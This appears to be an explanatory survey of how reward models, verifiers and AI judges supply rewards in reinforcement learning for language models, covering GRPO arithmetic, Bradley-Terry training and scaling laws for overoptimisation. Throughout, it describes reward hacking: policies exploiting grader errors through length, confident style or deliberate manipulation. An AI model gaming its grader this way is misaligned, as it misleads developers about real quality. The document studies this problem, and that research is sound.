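# How reward models, verifiers and AI judges scale in reinforcement learning

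## What supplies the reward when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 training steps with 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs to score. People cannot score outputs that fast, so a program or another model does it.

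The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete output sampled from it. A grader is any program or model that supplies the score, or reward, for a rollout. Some graders only compare a number with an answer key, while others are language models that judge the quality of an essay. Training moves the policy towards whatever earns reward, so the policy can learn to repeat outputs that the grader wrongly rewards. Developers can build better graders by putting more resources into them, but policies improve too, and it is not obvious that graders improve as quickly.

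### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem with a known answer. The policy writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The grader gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A training algorithm then converts the eight rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each solution did than the others. An optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to raise the probability of the words in solutions with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

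A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and still used it to train the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and takes the group's own average as the expectation:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

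If three of the eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = −0.77. The advantages always sum to zero. For rewards with only two values, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a correct solution as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct solutions, here √(5/3), so a correct solution gets a much larger advantage when correct solutions are rare.

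| Correct out of eight | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

When all eight rewards are equal, as in the last row, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards, however good or bad the solutions were. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain no correct solution (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66), and the computer time spent on those groups is wasted. One remedy, used in the GRPO variant DAPO, is to keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer; *Reasoning Curriculum*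 (2025) trains its mathematics model this way. Another is to give hard problems more rollouts and easy ones fewer, which is the aim of *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026).

Fractional scores can cause a subtler problem. Suppose seven rollouts score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones. If the 0.01 difference is grader noise, the policy trains on it as strongly as it would on that correct answer. The variant Dr. GRPO still subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a difference that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) isolates. The eighth rollout would then have an advantage of less than 0.01.

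### From answer keys to judges

Graders differ mainly in how much judgement the task requires of them. An exact checker needs almost none. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the model had to give its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. Its code for programming contests had to pass a set of test cases. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek chose it for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models tended to exploit learned graders in large training runs, and retraining the graders took substantial resources.

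Most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. For these requests, the traditional grader is a reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Its training data are usually comparisons, in which a person (or another model) has seen two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the gap between two scores as a statement about probability:

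P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that the model expects people to prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

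If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13; if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this loss to train the reward model behind its early instruction-following models. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself, and adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss. Such a shift doesn't affect GRPO either, which subtracts the group's mean score.

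A reward model of this kind scores the finished answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, after training on step-by-step labels. DeepSeekMath describes a version of GRPO for process reward models in which the advantage of each word is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so the penalty for a mistake depends on where it occurs. An intermediate type, the outcome reward model, estimates as the solution unfolds whether it will end in a correct answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that authors use that name inconsistently.

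A verifier is a grader that decides whether a solution is correct. It can be an ordinary scoring model or a language model that writes out its check. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to go through a solution step by step and then answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", using the probability of "Yes" as the score. In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each with 20% off as a bundle. The solution being checked missed the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concluded that he saves $42 instead of $34. A conventional scoring model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the generative verifier found the faulty step and gave it 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, but it shows how writing out the check is meant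 to help a verifier catch errors.

For tasks such as giving advice or writing fiction, where "correct" has no exact meaning, a language model can judge quality. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while an answer-only judge gives the verdict immediately. Either can work from a general instruction to pick the more helpful answer, or from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the patient to seek emergency care". With a rubric, the judge usually decides on each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results into one reward. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) says rubric-based training is increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. A rubric breaks a vague question into smaller ones, but a model still has to answer them, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends heavily on that model's quality.

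DeepSeek has moved along this range. For general requests, DeepSeek-R1 relied on conventional reward models, one of them trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. The developers used these rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with longer training the model risked learning to exploit them. For DeepSeek-V4, they kept rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check, but replaced scalar reward models on other tasks with a generative grader that uses rubrics. The policy itself is the grader, and reinforcement learning trains both its grading and its answers. This can only work if the model is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them on the first try. Researchers measure this as the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's results improve when it uses its own verification to filter or reweight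 its outputs.

### One answer or two, one call or many

A pointwise grader scores each answer by itself, while a pairwise grader compares two answers and picks the better one. People often find comparing easier than scoring, and many judge prompts copy the pairwise format. But GRPO needs a number for every rollout, and comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 judgements. Pairwise judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. When DeepSeek collected its 66,000 pairs, it queried the judging model four times per pair with the order shuffled and averaged the results.

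A conventional reward model returns the same score every time it is given the same prompt and answer, so repeating the query adds nothing. A generative grader run with some randomness writes a different critique each time, and its verdicts vary with the critiques. Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 such checks per solution. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had their grader score answers from 1 to 10 and added up the scores from several runs. Eight runs give totals between 8 and 80, which leaves fewer ties within a group. These finer distinctions may not be real, because averaging reduces errors that vary from run to run but not mistakes that the grader makes every time.

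### When the score is wrong

A false positive is a bad output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. GRPO can magnify both. If all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake, that solution gets an advantage of +2.65, and the policy learns an error from a group that should have taught it nothing. If all eight are correct and the grader rejects one, that solution gets −2.65. The two advantages are equal in size, but *OS-Themis* (2026), which builds graders for models that operate graphical interfaces, treats false positives as more harmful because they reinforce incorrect behaviour.

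Graders are usually tested for static accuracy, which is how often they agree with correct labels on a fixed set of examples. *RewardBench* (2024) was an early public test of this type. Static accuracy treats all errors alike. Suppose two graders are each right 95% of the time, but one errs at random and the other accepts any answer that opens with a confident summary. They get the same score, but a policy trained against the second can learn to write confident summaries. Exploitability is the amount of undeserved reward that a policy can obtain from a grader when trained against it. No fixed set of examples can measure it, because the outputs that matter do not exist until training produces them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) makes the related point that as the policy changes, its outputs drift away from those the reward model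 was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the score the policy is trained on, from the true reward, the quality that score is meant to measure. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward stalls or falls.

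Two further terms, best-of-n and KL divergence, describe how strongly a developer optimises against a grader. In best-of-n, the policy produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one the grader scores highest. This changes no weights, but a larger n gives the grader more chances to pick something that only looks good. In training, the common measure is the KL divergence between the current policy and its starting point. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become since the start. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Many training runs subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence to keep the policy close to its starting point, though practice varies widely. DeepSeekMath weighted the penalty at 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.001, while Reasoning Curriculum left it out to encourage exploration. DeepSeek-R1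 also replaced the comparison model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far it drifted in total.

### Standing in for the truth

True reward is easy to measure on a mathematics problem with a reliable answer key. Measuring it on open-ended work would require careful human marking at every stage of training, so most studies instead use a reference judge, often called the gold judge. This is a stronger model, or a panel of models, that scores the policy's outputs but plays no part in the training. If the training grader's scores rise while the reference judge's do not, the researchers conclude that the policy is hacking the reward.

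A reference judge that shares a blind spot with the training grader will approve the same bad outputs, so the hacking will look like progress. The reference judge may also value different things from the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges using rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without rubrics preferred the model from before the training, even when the training used a stronger grader. Whether the training helped depends on which judges one believes, so a finding of this type should be stated together with the reference used.

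### Two meanings of a better grader

Developers can scale a grader by giving it more parameters, training it on more data, or letting it use more computation per verdict. A grader can use more computation by reasoning longer, or by sampling several verdicts and combining them. Conventional reward models are largely unable to use more computation per verdict.

Spending more on a grader may make it more accurate and may make it train a better policy, but one doesn't guarantee the other. GRPO uses only the differences in reward among rollouts for the same prompt, and a grader that scores well on a test pairing strong answers with weak ones can still fail to separate eight similar rollouts from one policy. A grader can also become more accurate on average while still making the one error that a policy can exploit.

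Liu and colleagues compared their 27-billion-parameter grader with models of up to 671 billion parameters on labelled benchmarks, and found that sampling more verdicts could improve accuracy more than adding parameters did. These benchmarks measure a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers. To measure its effect on the policy, researchers have to repeat the training with each grader and change nothing else. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this on science questions. It keeps the starting policy, data, optimiser and rubric weights fixed, varies only the judge that supplies the reward, and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to grade the final policies. This method requires a full training run per grader, and the results of this study still depend on how GPT-4o grades answers.

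## What happens when a model is optimised against a fixed reward model?

The simplest way to use a reward model is to train it once, freeze it, and optimise a policy against it for as long as the scores keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that the true reward rises, peaks and then falls under this procedure, and that two short formulas describe the curve. Much of the later work on overoptimisation uses either these formulas or the paper's experimental design.

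### A model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's instruction-following work as their reference judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the reference judge's scores for the policy's answers.

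One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy's first answer rambled about mussels. From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge". From 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The reference reward model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, the small model picked an answer about potholes. The reference scored this at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so it makes mistakes too. Results for single questions are often this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

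### Where the curves peak

Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, 10 samples give a KL of 1.4, 1,000 samples give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10. In reinforcement learning there is no such shortcut, and researchers have to estimate the divergence from the policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves, with the starting policy's true reward set to zero:

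best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a governs the early gains, and b governs how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Gao and colleagues chose these forms because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

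Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n formula expands to a·d − b·d², which has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). The other curve has slope a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The table works through both formulas for a = 1 and b = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
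| Location of the peak | d = a/2b | d = exp(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/4b | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Return to the starting level | d = a/b | d = exp(a/b) |
| Example: location of the peak | d = 1.25 (KL 1.6) | d = 4.48 (KL 20) |
| Example: height of the peak | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| Example: return to the starting level | d = 2.5 (KL 6.3) | d = 12.2 (KL 148) |

In the best-of-n column, the ideal number of samples is about 12. By about 1,400 samples, the chosen answer is on average no better than a single random sample, even though its reward model score keeps rising.

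The table doesn't show which method is better, because the two have different coefficients. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's outputs, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, and some of the changes increase KL without affecting the reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the largest reward gain possible for a given KL. On safety and summarisation tasks, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. KL is therefore a poor way to compare methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted their results against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

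### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances:

expected gain in true reward = gain in proxy reward × Var(true) ÷ (Var(true) + Var(noise))

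If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the reward model's score is a gain in true reward, so the true reward never goes down. It falls only if the reward model is wrong in a way that gets worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually produce answers that are too long. They attribute b mostly to this kind of failure, and link the shortfall in a to noise. In the discussion below Leo Gao's forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader doubted that the two effects separate so neatly, and the respondent agreed that the division is blurry beyond simple cases of noise.

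The single peak has some theoretical support. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n, given some technical conditions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise then fall, or fall then rise. They compare a rise followed by a fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

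Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that optimisation can quickly amplify such errors. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two outputs are equally good and were equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one of them by one point. With λ = 1, the overrated output becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.25 makes it 55 times as likely, so a small error can dominate the policy's behaviour when optimisation is strong.

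### What a larger reward model or more data buys

With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed, so a larger reward model gave about the same early gains but let improvement continue for longer. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the best-of-n peak from 0.63 to 0.83. The reinforcement learning peak rises from 1.79 to 3.09 and moves from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers b by about the same amount. This can't continue forever, since b would reach zero and the curve would never turn down, so the trend is only a guide within roughly the range Gao and colleagues tested.

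With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on the Bradley-Terry objective. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss only to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Beyond the threshold, more data improved the true reward for all sizes, and larger reward models generally benefited faster. But a and b changed less regularly with data than with size, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for the relationship.

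They also asked whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. The evidence weakly suggested that they do. If this were generally true, developers could judge a reward model from a fixed test and skip the training run. However, these reward models shared an architecture and learned from the same reference, so their errors were probably more alike than those of graders from different developers.

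The reinforcement learning formula also predicts the effect of replacing the reward model partway through training. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model and the same coefficients. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is b·d·log k higher than with a single stage. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the gain can't keep growing with k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later found in a simulation that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, though the improvements started to level off after three rounds.

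### Stronger policies and KL penalties

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation. True reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical, which suggests that the more capable policy didn't find the reward model's errors sooner. This is mildly reassuring about whether a fixed grader can cope with a better policy, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may break down for models that are.

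In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the true reward, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for an answer-only judge at four penalty weights.

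The penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing reward hacking below the starting model's level. A strong penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting model, which undid that improvement and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) identifies a different weakness when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but more likely than under a normal distribution. A policy can then raise its average proxy reward through a few vastly overrated outputs while its KL divergence from the starting model stays low.

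Some recent training recipes leave out the KL penalty when rules supply the reward, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They propose penalising large gradients instead, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where small changes to an output change its score a lot. This did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, including when a GPT model judged summaries. Their theory doesn't rule out a policy settling where the proxy reward is flat but wrong.

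### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference methods adjust the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, treats the policy as its own reward model:

implicit reward of an answer = β × log(its probability now ÷ its probability at the start)

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. Since no fixed reward model scores increasingly unusual outputs, one could hope that overoptimisation would disappear.

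Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, which sets how strongly KL is constrained. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Loosely constrained runs often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

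Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't establish which formula describes it.

With direct methods, smaller models overoptimised more. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In a direct method the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. This result therefore need not conflict with the earlier finding that policy size made no difference.

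Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. In one simple case, a prompt has three possible answers, and one person preferred the first to the second while another preferred the second to the first. If the starting policy gave those two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever they remain equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third answer, which nobody has rated. With real data, almost all possible answers are unrated. This also helps to explain why, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had no visible relationship with the win rate. Generating new answers during training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms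 with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites evidence that such online variants also overoptimise, but perform better at the same KL.

### How much optimisation the data can support

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing formula for data. If a developer trains a reward model on M comparisons and allows the policy a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

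√(the smaller of log M and K)

The argument starts from a simplified setting with a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction p of the pool is relevant. All knowledge of the rewards comes from the M comparisons. Two separate limits then apply to any policy.

The KL budget sets one limit on how much reward a policy can gain. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards earns the average. A standard inequality from information theory shows that a policy within KL divergence K of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved a similar square-root limit for rewards without heavy tails, but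 that result doesn't involve the amount of data.

The other limit comes from the amount of comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the remaining answers, so choosing one of them does no better than average in expectation. At best, a policy can pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers. The expected gain is then at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

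Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to these limits. With M comparisons, the developer can take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the maximum once both budgets are large. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, but averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

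To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average reference score at any n. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward models, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The √(log M) line accounted for 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter models and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter models, and about 95–96% when noise flipped a third of the labels.

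These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. A line in plain log M fitted the smallest reward models almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6, so the two curves are hard to tell apart over that range. For the larger reward models without label noise, the square root did fit significantly better. Aouad and colleagues also found the same pattern with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweights existing samples by their proxy reward, but they didn't train any policies. The theory also assumes that the reference's scores are normally distributed, and they weren't quite.

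### The price of a larger KL budget

The law implies that K should be about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one goes beyond what the data can support. Setting p aside, doubling the useful budget requires squaring the number of comparisons, because 2 log M = log(M²). The useful budget is 6.9 with 1,000 comparisons and 13.8 with a million. Starting from the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used, doubling the budget would take 8.1 billion. This would raise the maximum gain by a factor of √2, or 41%. Doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the maximum by about 3%.

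Doubling the budget requires squaring only the number of relevant comparisons, pM, which takes less data when p is small. If 1% of the pool is relevant to each prompt, 1,000 comparisons support a budget of 2.3, and 10,000 support twice that. But p is a stylised quantity that Aouad and colleagues don't estimate for real data, so the law describes how a budget should grow with data, but not what budget a developer should set.

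The law also differs from the older curves when K is too large. It levels off, because the policy has used all the information in the comparisons about which answers are good. In the theoretical construction, the reward model gives every answer its expected true reward given the data, so an unfamiliar answer gets an average score. Once the curve is flat, optimising harder doesn't change the true reward on average. But the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained gave high scores to unfamiliar answers that didn't deserve them, so the true reward fell, and both fitted formulas eventually take it below its starting level.

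The two accounts are compatible, because Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak and chose the best n for each reward model after seeing the reference's scores. A developer without a reference can't choose n this way. If the true reward levels off, training for too long wastes compute, but if it falls, the extra training makes the model worse while raising the proxy reward.

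## Does a larger judge train a better model?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model let the policy improve for longer, but their largest had only 3 billion parameters. Researchers have since tested graders of up to 235 billion parameters, some trained on real human preferences. Larger graders generally score better on fixed tests and train better policies. But a higher test score does not reliably lead to a better policy, and a more accurate grader sometimes trains a worse one.

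### Size, data and static accuracy

For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, then measured the models' Bradley-Terry loss on test sets from other sources. The results depended heavily on the type of test.

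Some tests pair a good answer with one that is well written but contains a planted error or misses the point of the question. On these, the loss fell along a power law for all three model sizes (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters), meaning that each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same percentage. Six other test sets used questions with a correct answer, in mathematics, code and factual knowledge. With more training data, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on harder ones, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. On subjective preferences, whether from crowd votes, expert ratings or GPT-4's judgements, more training data didn't reduce the loss at any size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter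 one.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Early in training, a reward model picked the better answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer of the two, but only 57% when it was the shorter. The lower figure rose steadily with more data, as the model came to rely less on length. Crowd voters and GPT-4 tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that ignores style loses points on their tests. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the largest model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the crowd and expert tests. More training data still didn't help after the adjustment, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

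*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a series of smaller reward models on 26 million curated comparisons. The table gives scores for the four based on Alibaba's Qwen3. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
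| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning questions | 66.3 | 69.4 | 64.3 | 67.3 |

The average RM-Bench score rises by about 2.9 points per doubling of model size between the two smallest models, then by 2.1, then by 1.5. Larger models improve mostly by resisting misleading style, and their reasoning scores show no trend with size. The choice of base model can matter more than size. A reward model built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained on the same data averaged 85.8, which is 6.5 points above the Qwen3 model of the same size. That difference is larger than the gap between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

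The benefit of more data also depends on the quality of the comparisons. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, their reward model did not improve. Curated pairs kept improving it, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, filtering by human annotators added 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Aouad and colleagues measured slow but steady returns to data using comparisons labelled by the same model that later scored the results. Preferences gathered from more than 40 public sources, many of them labelled by various other models, lack that consistency.

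A reward model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it resists hacking. *HARVE* (2026) paired good answers with hacked versions and recorded how often eight public reward models, of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher. The models' averages ranged from 68% to 84%. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most types of hack than models of 3 and 8 billion parameters from another developer. The models differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a large reward model isn't necessarily robust.

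### The same test score, different policies

The smoothest scaling comes from a training objective that needs no human preferences. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, gave a reward model a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. They trained it to score the candidate higher if it came from the same policy as the reference. Across five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss closely followed this formula, where N is the number of parameters:

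loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

The loss measures how well the model tells policies apart. It falls by 2.9% with each doubling in model size and by 9% with a tenfold increase. But when the researchers fine-tuned versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on human rankings, the two scored about the same on tests of human preference.

The larger reward model trained better policies than the smaller one, a difference that the preference tests had not shown. Dou and colleagues used each to train four policies, giving the reward model a reference answer for every prompt, and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters rose from 47.4 to 52.7 with the smaller reward model and to 56.3 with the larger one. The larger reward model's advantage was 1.9 points for a Qwen policy with 32 billion parameters and about 0.6 for each of the other two policies. Reward models built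 without the pre-training stage also remained competitive on the preference tests, but one of the policies scored 2 to 3 points lower when trained with them.

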